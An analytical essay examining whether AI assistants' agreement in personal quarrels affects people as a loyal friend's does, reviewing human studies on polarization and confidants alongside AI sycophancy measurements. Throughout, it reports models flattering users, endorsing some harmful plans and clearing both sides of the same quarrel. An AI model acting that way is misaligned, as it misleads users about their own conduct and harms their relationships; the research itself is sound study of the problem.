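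Other changes to a feed seem to affect those feelings slightly. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They tried five changes, such as promoting posts that supporters of both parties would find valuable, or adding news from a range of reliable outlets. Together these reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between the parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, equal to about two and a half years of its average growth in recent decades. In an earlier experiment that Stray and colleagues describe, demoting polarizing posts on X for ten days narrowed the gap by 2.1 points.

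The two experiments changed how posts portrayed the other side, or how much people heard from outside their own, rather than just removing agreement. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly, but the contrast with the Facebook result suggests that steady agreement may matter less than steady contempt for people who disagree. Adding disagreement alone can backfire. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which conservatives grew more extreme after an automated account showed them posts from the other side.

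### Half an hour with people who agree

Unlike reading a feed, discussing a subject with like-minded people involves getting responses. Each person can supply arguments the others had not thought of and see which remarks they approve of. Psychologists have long found that such groups tend to end up more extreme than their members were at the start, an effect they call group polarization.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 Colorado citizens. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. After the discussions, the liberals had become more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. But every group was like-minded, so the study can't show whether mixed groups would have behaved differently.

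Hobolt and colleagues made the missing comparison between like-minded and mixed groups. They recruited 724 Labour and Conservative supporters in England and assigned most of them, by alphabetical order of first name, to Zoom groups of six to eight. Half the groups had supporters of only one party, and the rest had equal numbers from each. Each group spent 30 minutes discussing a government plan to restrict asylum, with a facilitator who did little more than keep the conversation going.

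The two sides were already far apart before the discussion. Conservatives rated their support for the plan at 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and Labour supporters rated theirs at 2.2. Afterwards, the gap was well over one point larger among people from like-minded groups than among people from mixed ones. Affective polarization was also about 5 points higher in the like-minded groups, or slightly less than a quarter of a standard deviation. That is a striking result for half an hour with strangers, but participants answered the final questions straight after the discussion, and the effect may have faded by the following week. On several of the measures of feeling towards the parties, only Labour supporters showed a clear effect.

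Most of the 5-point difference came from the mixed groups, whose members became about 3 points less polarized. People who had talked only to their own side became about 2 points more polarized. Like-minded conversation therefore did harm mainly by taking the place of mixed conversation, which would have reduced polarization. The same may be true when an assistant replaces an honest friend.

Agreement within a group does not always make its members more extreme. Hobolt and colleagues cite studies in which like-minded groups became more moderate because the organisers required respect and openness to other opinions. The groups that polarized had no such rules, and group chats also lack them.

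If half an hour can shift people this much, years of agreeable or disagreeable friends should also affect them. Robison, Leeper and Druckman (2016), in *Do Disagreeable Political Discussion Networks Undermine Attitude Strength?*, looked for such an effect in a national survey that followed Americans through 2008 and 2009. Respondents named the people they talked to about politics, reported how much each one differed from them, and gave their own opinions on eight issues, from taxing high earners to the rights of terrorism suspects. The researchers tested whether people with more disagreement around them held less extreme opinions or cared less about the issues.

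On the whole, people with more disagreement around them did not hold weaker attitudes. Robison and colleagues tested eight issues using two measures of disagreement and two of attitude strength, and one of the 32 estimates was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce one or two. The exception was same-sex marriage, where people with a lot of disagreement around them scored 2.93 on a four-point scale of extremity and people with little scored 3.11.

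This study was also observational, so the bridge problem applies to it too. Unmeasured differences between people can hide an influence as easily as they can imitate one. The effects of disagreement may also cancel out, if some people learn from a friend's objections and soften while others think up replies and hold their views more firmly. The survey also asked about disagreement in general, and a friend who votes differently may agree about prescription drugs. An earlier set of studies did find weaker attitudes among people in disagreeable company, but the researchers had also given their participants strong persuasive arguments. Perhaps disagreement changes people's attitudes mainly when it comes with good reasons, which political talk between friends often lacks.

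### When a friend takes sides

How political opinions respond to agreeable company is a poor guide to what will happen to the woman and her sister. She has heard arguments about taxes and immigration all her life, so one more voice will rarely change her mind much. The friend she calls may have more influence on her opinion of the birthday dinner, because she formed it only a few hours ago and the friend may be the only other person who ever hears about it.

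That friend is her confidant, the person she would normally go to with a personal problem. Psychologists generally regard a good confidant as responsive, meaning that they make the other person feel understood, validated and cared for. In *Validation of Negativity*, Lemay, Ryan and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when the problem is a quarrel with somebody else. They ran three one-time surveys, three experiments and one study that observed people's behaviour.

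They found that a confidant who feels close to someone wants to be responsive, and so endorses their anger at the other party. This strengthens the friendship, because the angry person takes it as a sign of care and goes on confiding. But the angry person also comes to think worse of their adversary's morals, and becomes less willing to forgive and less committed to their relationship with that person. Because people keep confiding in the friends who take their side, they gradually come to depend on the confidants who are worst for their other relationships.

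In an article for The Conversation, the researchers gave percentages comparing people whose partners had taken their side in a quarrel with people whose partners had not.

| Response to the adversary | Partner took their side | Partner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the adversary | 56% | 19% |
| Tried to live as if the adversary did not exist | 41% | 15% |
| Wanted to see the adversary "hurt and miserable" | 20% | 6% |

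These differences are large, but the article describes them as associations and does not link them to any of the experiments. Some of the gap may therefore come from shared surroundings, here the quarrels themselves. If a colleague behaved appallingly, a husband is more likely to say so, and his wife is more likely to avoid the colleague whatever her husband says. Selection may also contribute, because people may take their complaints to whoever is most likely to agree. The case that confidants influence people rests on the three experiments, whose results fitted the same chain.

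The friend who takes the woman's side may sincerely agree with her. In *Cognitive and Behavioral Biases Toward Close Partners in Conflict with Others*, a dissertation that Lemay supervised, people imagined a conflict in which the victim was either a stranger or someone close to them. They blamed the offender more, and were more willing to say so, when the victim was close. The same happened when people recalled real conflicts. Loyal friends apparently tend to believe what they say, so the woman gains little by asking her friend to be honest, because the friend's honest opinion is already biased in her favour.

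Taking sides also benefits the friend. Bosson, Johnson and colleagues, in *Interpersonal chemistry through negativity*, found that people remembered sharing more dislikes than likes of other people with their closest friends. In an experiment, discovering a shared dislike of a third person also predicted warmth towards a stranger more strongly than discovering a shared liking did. A friend who agrees that the sister is impossible may well feel closer to the woman afterwards, which gives both a reason to return to the subject.

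### Listening or reframing

A confidant can also be kind without endorsing the anger, for example by offering a less hostile explanation of what the other person did. *Why venting at work just makes you angrier*, an article from the University of Georgia, describes an experiment that compared this kind of reframing with plain listening. Researchers separated pairs of friends. One friend took a deliberately unfair test, in which the tester stopped early and marked correct answers as wrong. Meanwhile, the researchers trained the other friend either to reframe what had happened or to avoid reframing it.

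The friends then worked on an art project together, and the trained one casually asked how the test had gone. Participants whose friends reframed the episode reported fewer negative feelings towards the testers and were much more likely to help clean up afterwards, which the researchers had presented as a favour to the testers. This is useful evidence because the researchers chose which friend would reframe and measured what participants did as well as what they said.

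The same researchers surveyed bus drivers and found that those who talked to co-workers about unfair treatment were angrier and less hopeful. The survey is much weaker evidence that venting is harmful, since drivers with worse supervisors presumably have more to talk about and be angry about. The experiment doesn't establish that venting is harmful either, because all of its participants talked to a friend. It shows that reframing is better than listening, but not that listening is worse than not talking at all.

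Being listened to has benefits of its own. Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* describes studies in which participants recalled something that had made them angry and discussed it with an experimenter. Participants' mood returned to normal if the experimenter validated their feelings, but generally kept getting worse if the experimenter dismissed them. A friend who tells the woman that anybody would have been upset is probably helping her, at least that evening, but telling her that the sister did it on purpose is a different kind of support.

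Reframing can also be wrong. In the Georgia experiment the testers had cheated the participants, so the friend who suggested a kinder explanation was talking them out of an accurate judgement. That did no harm over an art project, but it might if the complaint were about a violent husband or a dishonest employer. In another experiment, 651 people of colour imagined telling a confidant about an experience of racism. They felt worse and ruminated more if they imagined the confidant reframing the experience than if they imagined the confidant validating it. A loss of forgiveness is harmful only where forgiveness was the better course. It probably was for the woman, because the car had broken down, but neither she nor her friend knew about the breakdown.

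### Repeated talk and repeated flattery

Most of these experiments involve a single conversation, whereas friends can return to the same problem for months. Psychologists call it co-rumination when friends repeatedly discuss a problem, speculating about its causes and dwelling on how bad it feels. In a 2007 study, Amanda Rose and her colleagues followed schoolchildren for six months. Children who co-ruminated more grew closer to their friends, but girls, unlike boys, also became more depressed and anxious. Children with more symptoms of depression and anxiety also later co-ruminated more, so the link seems to run in both directions.

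In co-rumination, as in the pattern Lemay's group found, the same conversations that do the damage also benefit the friendship. But the friend does not have to agree with anything for this to happen. Going over the quarrel every night could make the woman miserable even if her friend stayed neutral about the sister.

Some people also hear repeated agreement from those who depend on them. *Set Up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) used surveys to study the chief executives of large American companies. Those whose colleagues flattered them and echoed their opinions more were more confident in their own strategic judgement. When their companies did badly, they were less likely to change course and more likely to eventually lose their jobs. Confident executives may attract flatterers, which would explain part of the link. Still, the study follows agreement further than most, from what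 people think of themselves to what they do and what happens to them as a result. It also shows correction coming late and from outside, since a board of directors can dismiss an executive whom colleagues would not contradict.

### How large the human effect is

The formula that Hart and colleagues used to convert odds into standard deviations puts these results on roughly the same scale. The last two rows below are the percentages from Lemay's group, converted with this formula.

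| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded posts for three months | Eight political attitudes | None found; less than 0.12 |
| Stray and colleagues | Redesigned feeds for six months | Affective polarization | 0.03 |
| Hobolt and colleagues | Like-minded or mixed discussion for 30 minutes | Affective polarization | Just under 0.25 |
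| The Conversation | Partner took one's side or did not | Wanting the adversary hurt | About 0.75 |
| The Conversation | Partner took one's side or did not | Avoiding the adversary | About 0.93 |

The last two figures probably overestimate influence, for the reasons already given, and avoiding a colleague is a different kind of outcome from disliking a political party. But the order of the rows makes sense. A feed is a small part of what people hear about politics, and most of it isn't addressed to anyone in particular. A confidant responds to a person's own account of a specific event, often before anyone else has heard it, and the person can act on that response the same evening, for example by deciding not to call a sister.

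An assistant that is told about the birthday dinner is in much the same position as the confidant, so the weak results from Facebook offer little reassurance about its possible effects. Several AI experiments have used personal quarrels partly for this reason. The human evidence also suggests that if an assistant adds no risk, this may only mean that a loyal friend was already doing as much damage.

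## Do AI assistants agree with people more than their friends do?

People hear more agreement because of an agreeable assistant only if it agrees with them more often than the people they would otherwise have asked. In a family quarrel, those people are usually friends or a partner. In the best-known measurement, AI models approved of people's behaviour far more often than strangers on the internet did, but nobody yet knows how either compares with a friend.

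### How the researchers counted approval

Cheng and colleagues gathered 11,587 messages of three kinds. Of these, 3,027 were open requests for personal advice. Another 2,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was wrong. In all 2,000, the vote had gone against the person asking. The other 6,560 were single sentences describing a harmful action or plan, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

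Between March and August 2025 the researchers put these messages to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. For the quarrels, each model had to answer with one of the forum's two verdicts. For everything else, GPT-4o sorted the replies into open approval, open disapproval, implicit approval (for example, helping with a plan without commenting on it) and neutral replies. When two students sorted a sample by hand, they agreed on only 49% of replies using all four groups, but on 84% when the choice was just between open approval and open disapproval. The researchers therefore based their main measure, the action endorsement rate, on those two groups:

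action endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies).

On the open advice questions, the models' endorsement rate was "48% higher than humans on average". They also sided with 51% of the posters the Reddit community judged to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

The 48% is easy to misread. If people approve 39% of the time, "48% higher" would normally mean about 58%. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took the study's overall figure of 49% in this way, and told readers that a chatbot was "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm their view. But the counts in an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues show that the figure is in percentage points. Among the human replies that took a clear stand, 369 approved and 574 disapproved, which gives 369/943 = 39.1%.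 The models ranged from 77.2% to 94.3% and averaged 87.4%, so

87.4 − 39.1 = 48.3 percentage points,

87.4 / 39.1 = 2.2.

The models' approval rate was therefore more than double the human one, a much larger gap than "49 percent more likely" suggests.

However, the measure ignores most of the replies, because most took no clear stand. The same counts allow a comparison that includes them.

| Replies to open advice questions | Approve | Disapprove | Neither clearly |
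|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models approved about twice as often as people did and disapproved about a sixth as often, so much of the gap comes from the models criticising less. The woman who made the cutting remark would most likely get a reply that didn't openly judge her, from either a model or a stranger. That may still feel like support, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

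The 47% figure for harmful actions is less reliable. GPT-5's rate, for example, was 57%, but 92% of its replies took no clear stand, and it openly approved of only 284 of the 6,421 statements. The result shows that models sometimes endorse harmful plans, but without a human figure for these statements, it doesn't show that they do so more than people.

### Who the humans were

Of the 3,027 human answers to the open questions, 2,988 were top-rated Reddit replies and 39 came from professional advice columnists. A stranger on Reddit loses nothing by being blunt, and other readers may even upvote it, whereas the woman's friend has to think about seeing her again.

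The human approval rate for the quarrels was 0% by construction, because the researchers picked posts on which the community had condemned the poster. Individual strangers would approve more often than that. If 70 out of 100 commenters say a poster was wrong and 30 approve, the study still records no human approval. The 51% is a useful measure of how often models contradict a crowd's verdict, but it doesn't measure how much more they approve than a typical person does.

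In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the Peking University biologist Shaoshuai Meng questioned the human baseline for judging AI sycophancy. Meng wrote that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an assistant to play. They had used people with no stake in the quarrel because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. Their results also held when they used paid online workers as the baseline. But those workers were strangers too, and the researchers accept that whether closer advisers would narrow or widen the gap between AI and human agreement "remains an open question".

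The gap would probably narrow if AI assistants were compared with friends. Confidants tend to take sides, as the research on quarrels found, and they often believe what they say. If friends approved 70% of the time, the gap on open advice questions would shrink from 48 points to 17, and at 87% it would disappear. Both approval rates are guesses, because no study seems to have given the same dilemmas to people's friends or partners and counted how often they approve.

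The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues comes closer in one respect, because its participants talked to a live human adviser. In the records of those conversations, the chatbots offered more facts and more often stated an opinion and gave reasons for it, which suggests that the human advisers also made less effort. But the experiment compared chatbots with "another human", and a friend might well have tried harder.

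A better study would not be hard to design. Several hundred people could each describe a recent quarrel and send the same description to the friend they would normally confide in, their partner, a stranger and several assistants. The friends would have to answer as they usually would, without knowing that their approval was being measured. Raters who didn't know the source of each reply could then classify the replies as Cheng and colleagues did. Ideally, the researchers would also get the other party's account, to judge whether the approval was warranted. They would need to report the spread among friends as well as the average, because the range test depends on the most agreeable friends.

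### What happens in real conversations

Test questions also can't show how often assistants are sycophantic when people bring them their own problems. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) offers some evidence. The company randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model then checked whether Claude had pushed back where appropriate, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoken frankly.

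The grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations were 12% of the guidance conversations, so they made up about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 = 3% of the total, out of 9%). A common failure was to agree that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. The woman's question about her sister is therefore the kind that Claude handled relatively badly.

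Users' behaviour explains part of the pattern. People objected to Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with objections and 9% of those without. Someone who argues with an assistant until it takes their side is choosing agreement, much as someone does who rings one friend after another until one agrees, though arguing with the assistant takes less time.

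The 25% for Claude isn't directly comparable with the 51% of Reddit posters the models sided with. All those posters had lost the vote, whereas many of Claude's users were presumably in the right, and agreeing with them was not a failure. Anthropic also graded its own product with its own model, although staff checked a small number of the grades by hand. And the analysis doesn't compare Claude with people. Of the people asking for guidance, 22% mentioned that they had also turned to friends, family, professionals or other sources, but the transcripts can't show what those sources told them.

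### Newer models

All the models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now at least a year old. Age alone may not matter much, since *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model in a large comparison was sycophantic, with no significant trend since 2024. But developers have been trying to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems in which users push back, and found that it was sycophantic half as often as the previous version when giving relationship guidance. The test was hard because the new model had to continue real conversations in which older versions had already given in. Other things also changed between the two versions, so the new training may not explain the whole drop.

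*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that were current in September 2026. In each of 390 scenarios, an AI program played a user who sent five messages, adapting its arguments to the model's answers. A second program graded the conversation from 1 (no problem) to 4 (sycophancy central to the reply or persistent), and anything above 1 counted as a failure. Grok 4.6 failed least often (26%), followed by GPT-6 Astra (27%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed most often (64%). About a third of the failures were severe. Nearly all of them (94%) came after the model's first reply, so tests that send a single message probably miss a lot of sycophancy.

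The researchers built the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so these rates don't estimate what ordinary users see. They wrote two versions of each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one, they kept that one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also one of the eight models tested, so its failure rate may be inflated. But the results do show that current models can still be sycophantic, and that their failure rates differ a lot. Scenarios about family and friends produced the most failures.

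Sycophancy also varies with how people reach a model. Researchers usually connect through a developer interface, while most of the public uses an app or website, where the company may add instructions about tone. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same Reddit quarrels through both routes. Averaged over four kinds of social sycophancy, ChatGPT's rate was 82% on the website and 64% through the developer interface. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic on their websites, but DeepSeek was less so. Some of these scores count comfort and softened criticism as sycophancy, so they are higher than a count of approvals would be.

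One of the four measures avoids that difficulty. Klem and Peters described 1,000 quarrels to each model, once from each side, and counted how often it cleared both parties. When a model does this, its verdict depends on who is asking. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82% of quarrels through the developer interface and in 43% on its website. If both sisters asked such an assistant about the birthday dinner, each could easily come away believing that an impartial judge had sided with her. A mutual friend who hates conflict might also tell each sister she was right, but the sisters could eventually compare what they were told and complain.

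### How much affirmation is right?

An assistant can approve of people's actions more than a stranger would without approving too much. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that endorsing someone's action in reply to an ordinary advice question may do no harm, so only some of the extra approval measured by the 48-point gap is sycophantic. Meng adds in a letter that making assistants less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathetic and less useful.

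*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) divides replies into five levels to try to find where support becomes excessive. The replies in the table are invented to show how each level might sound to the woman.

| Level | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Critical | You embarrassed your sister in front of guests, and her lateness doesn't excuse that. |
| Neutral | Lateness can upset a family, and so can criticism in public. |
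| Affirmative | It makes sense that you were upset for your father, though the remark may have hurt her. |
| Sycophantic | You were right to say it, and she needed to hear it. |
| Hyper-sycophantic | You showed real courage, and your father is lucky to have a daughter like you. |

About a thousand people read accounts of conflicts with replies at each level. They saw more sycophancy at each step up, with an especially large jump from affirmative to sycophantic. They trusted the assistant most when its replies were neutral or affirmative, and less when they were sycophantic. The one exception to the pattern was in personal relationship conflicts, such as the woman's quarrel, where people found the assistant warmer again at the most flattering level. The trust result seems to conflict with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, whose participants trusted an approving AI more than a disapproving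 one, but those experiments included no replies in between. People may prefer flattery to condemnation and still like moderate support best.

Yu and Rau then had ten models from 2026 respond to 20 real conflicts. The models gave more sycophantic replies to personal conflicts than to conflicts at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest for sycophancy, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, with averages above 4.3 on a seven-point scale. AI models did the scoring, and their ratings did not exactly match the human scale.

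Tests by Pulipaka and colleagues give some support to Meng's worry about empathy. The researchers gave models different standing instructions and measured separately how often the models failed to acknowledge what the user was feeling, to describe it accurately, and to leave the user's decisions to the user.

| Model | Instruction | Sycophancy failures | Failures to respond well to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
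| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Put accuracy first | 7% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Be accurate and warm | 25% | Under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Put accuracy first | 3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Be accurate and warm | 8% | Under 2% |

Asking only for accuracy made both models colder, as Meng's argument implies. Asking for warmth as well removed most of the sycophancy without making the models colder. The researchers had tuned that instruction to their own grading rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that an assistant can comfort the woman without telling her she was right.

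### Does the agreement go beyond the human range?

On present evidence, assistants don't pass the range test on agreement, which would require them to agree more than any human company does. The highest approval rate that Cheng and colleagues found on open advice questions was 94% of clear replies, for DeepSeek-V3. No study has measured the most agreeable friends, but a doting parent or colleagues who flatter a chief executive could match that rate. Claude avoided sycophancy in three-quarters of real conversations about relationships.

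If any assistant agrees with people more than even their most agreeable friends do, it will probably be about harmful actions. A friend who would defend the woman's remark at dinner might still object to a forged signature. Comparing how friends and models respond to plans like that would be a better test than asking them about birthday dinners, but there is no figure for how often people, even strangers, endorse such plans.

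Assistants may still change who gets constant agreement. A chief executive can have a whole staff of flatterers, whereas most people have at best one friend who always takes their side. The more sycophantic assistants offer something like that staff to anyone with a phone, which could give millions of people far more agreement than they are used to, even if none of them gets more than some executives already do.

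## Do agreement and understanding work differently when an AI gives them?

An assistant that agrees no more often than a loyal friend could still affect people differently because it is an AI. The woman might shrug off "you had every right to say it" from a machine, or take it more seriously than she would from a friend who always says such things. The source test is about whether either happens. In the experiments so far, being told they were right affected people about equally whoever seemed to be telling them, but how understood they felt depended partly on who they thought was listening.

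### Being told you were right

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants in total. Only one compared an AI with a supposed human, but the other two help show how large the effect of agreement is and what might explain it.

In the first, study 2a, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. The forum had condemned the poster in each case, but GPT-4o had not. In one quarrel, a man spending Christmas at his brother's house told his parents and siblings that his wife was six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had miscarried three weeks earlier, heard the news and spent the rest of Christmas in tears. Participants then read a reply saying either that they were not in the wrong, in this case because they had handled things "as cautiously as possible", or that they were, because the timing was inconsiderate. The researchers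 also varied the tone, so that some replies were impersonal, while others opened with "Hey there" and sounded like a close friend.

On a seven-point scale, people who read an agreeing reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right than people who read a disapproving one. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, as measured by questions about apologising, making things better and changing their own behaviour. The reply's tone made no significant difference to either result, so friendliness doesn't explain the effect.

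Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a letter to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. A letter is closer to real behaviour than a rating, but participants in study 2a were asked to explain why they were right or wrong, so the letters partly measure the same thing as the question about who was right.

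In Study 3, each of the 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own life, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a small party, and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the AI to regard the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to stay polite and empathic in both cases.

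The table gives the difference between the agreeing and disapproving replies in all three experiments. The percentages are relative to the average among people who got disapproval.

| Experiment | Situation | Also varied | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2a | Imagined quarrel, one reply | Warm or impersonal tone | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
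| Study 2b | Imagined quarrel, one reply | Human or AI label | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Study 3 | Own quarrel, eight-turn chat | Nothing | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. People know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, and they have usually partly made up their minds before they ask. Still, a one-point shift after a single short conversation is substantial.

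The replies may have had this effect partly because they rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. In study 3, the agreeing model brought it up in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who are thinking mainly about themselves have less reason to make amends. A friend who knows only the woman's side of the story would also leave out the other person's point of view.

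### The same reply under two labels

Study 2b comes closest to testing the effect of the source directly. Its 801 participants read the same imagined quarrels and the same impersonal replies as in study 2a. The researchers told some participants that another person had written the reply and told the rest that an AI had. In fact, an AI had produced every reply, so any difference between the groups had to come from what participants believed about who wrote it.

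The label did not significantly change how right people felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship, or how much the agreement influenced them. But people rated the supposed human higher for moral trustworthiness (by 1.09 points), competence (0.56) and the quality of the reply (0.64), and they were more inclined to return to that adviser (0.67).

Those higher marks make the main result more convincing, because a label that participants ignored or disbelieved would not have changed their ratings. They trusted the AI less, but it swayed them about as much anyway. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a similar result from an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policies shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labelling the messages as written by an AI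 or by a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the labels.

For a single message, this favours the view that AI agreement is the same in kind as human agreement. The effect seems to come from the content of the reply. It gives the woman reasons to think she was right, such as that her father deserved better and somebody had to say so, and those reasons are equally good or bad whether a machine or a person offers them. If agreement works this way, psychologists' findings on agreeable human advice should also apply to advice from an assistant.

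However, study 2b could have missed a noticeable difference between AI and human agreement, in either direction. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that an experiment of this size would miss a half-point difference nearly half the time. Half a point is about a third of the whole effect of agreement on feeling right.

The supposed human was also a stranger. The woman would otherwise ask a friend who knows her sister and has often taken her side. Lemay and colleagues found that people take such loyalty as a sign of care, so a friend's agreement might carry more weight than a stranger's. It might also carry less, if the woman reminds herself that this friend always backs her. An experiment could test this by giving people the same reply to a real quarrel and attributing it to a close friend, a stranger or an AI, but nobody seems to have run one.

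### A comparison group that disapproved

The main criticism of the three experiments is that participants received either agreement or disapproval, never a neutral reply. The gap between the groups could therefore mean that agreement made people more certain, that disapproval made them less certain, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that people often read neutral replies as agreement anyway.

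The points and percentages in the table imply that people who got agreement rated themselves in the right at roughly 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2 out of 7 in studies 2a, 2b and 3, while those who got disapproval averaged about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2. Since ratings after agreement barely varied, these averages suggest that the effect was smaller for real quarrels mainly because people resisted being told that they were wrong. The participants and quarrels differed between experiments, so this comparison is loose. But people with real quarrels may already have felt about 5 out of 7 in the right, in which case the agreeable assistant didn't change their view.

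The disapproving model was also an unusual adviser, because it condemned people whatever they had done. The agreeing model was a fair imitation of the assistants of 2025. To check how realistic their two models were, Cheng and colleagues gave the conversations from study 3 to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without the special instructions, and both endorsed the participants' actions about as often as the agreeing model did. The disapproving model's constant condemnation is a particular problem in study 3, because the researchers had deliberately looked for minor quarrels in which both sides had a case. Some participants were presumably in the right, and the disapproving model encouraged them to apologize when that would have been a mistake.

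None of this weakens the comparison between the AI and human labels much. In study 2b, people who read that they were right felt about equally right under either label, and the same was true of people who read that they were wrong. A neutral group would have helped show how much agreement changes people's judgments, but the researchers didn't need one to compare an AI's agreement with a person's.

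### Can people allow for an assistant's loyalty?

When a friend takes the woman's side, she knows that this friend would defend her against almost anyone, so she may treat "you were right" as weak evidence about the dinner. To discount an assistant's agreement in the same way, she would have to know that it tends to agree and adjust her conclusions.

In Study 2b, agreement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective, making them feel more right and less inclined to repair the relationship. In their written comments, people described agreeing models as "fair", "honest" or "objective". Someone who mistakes an adviser's loyalty for neutrality has no reason to discount its agreement. But the researchers measured how objective the adviser seemed and did not vary it, so some participants may have been convinced by the reply first and called the adviser objective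 as a result. The finding also covers both advisers labelled as AI and advisers labelled as human, so it doesn't show that people regard AI as more objective than humans.

If people regarded the AI as more objective, its agreement should have moved them more than the supposed human's did, but the effect wasn't detectably larger. Perhaps the label had little effect on how objective the adviser seemed. Or perhaps people did think the AI was more objective but also trusted it less, and the two effects cancelled out.

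Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* notes that participants called both kinds of model objective at the same rate, which would suggest that they couldn't tell when a model was being too agreeable. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from how many people brought up objectivity in their written comments after the live chat. Cheng and colleagues found that 7% of those who had talked to the agreeing model did so, compared with 8% of the others. More than nine in ten didn't mention it. A direct question about whether the model had simply taken their side might have shown a difference between the two groups.

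The style of the replies could also make sycophancy harder to notice, because models rarely tell people outright that they are right. In an example from Stanford University, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. A friend would probably have been blunter, and the user could more easily have noticed that the friend was making excuses for them.

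Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, thinks users know that models flatter them. He told the university that they don't realise the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Study 2b fits his view, because people rated the AI lower but did not adjust their own conclusions. General scepticism about AI may offer some protection. In study 2a, people with more favourable attitudes to AI shifted further towards feeling they were right, although the researchers found no reliable sign of this in the live chats.

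An AI assistant also has no settled role. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their reply to Meng, Cheng and colleagues point out that people often use one system as adviser, neutral outsider, editor and assistant. The woman knows to expect loyalty from her friend, but if her AI assistant corrected her tax return that morning, she may reasonably expect it to be just as willing to correct her about her sister.

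### Feeling understood

People usually want a confidant to do more than judge what they say. In 2004 the psychologists Harry Reis, Margaret Clark and John Holmes proposed that close relationships depend on "perceived partner responsiveness", the belief that another person understands, values and supports what matters most about oneself. They describe a process in which one person reveals something, the other responds, and the first decides whether the response shows understanding, validation and care. If it seems to, the first person feels closer and is likely to reveal more.

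The word "perceived" matters for the source test because a reason can persuade the woman no matter who gives it, but she can't feel cared for unless she believes that somebody cares. The theory therefore gives reason to expect that labeling a reply as AI-written will make it less comforting, even if the label doesn't make the verdict less persuasive.

AI assistants are good at putting understanding into words. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of diaries, interviews and chat transcripts, chatbots usually began by reflecting people's feelings back to them with phrases such as "That must've felt...", which is probably why some participants said they felt heard. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, people rated how heard they felt at an average of 5.43 after replies from a language model, 4.15 after replies from human experts and 4.39 after replies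 from non-experts. Lack of effort by the human writers does not seem to explain such gaps, because earlier researchers tried rewarding people for writing better replies and the gap did not shrink, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026).

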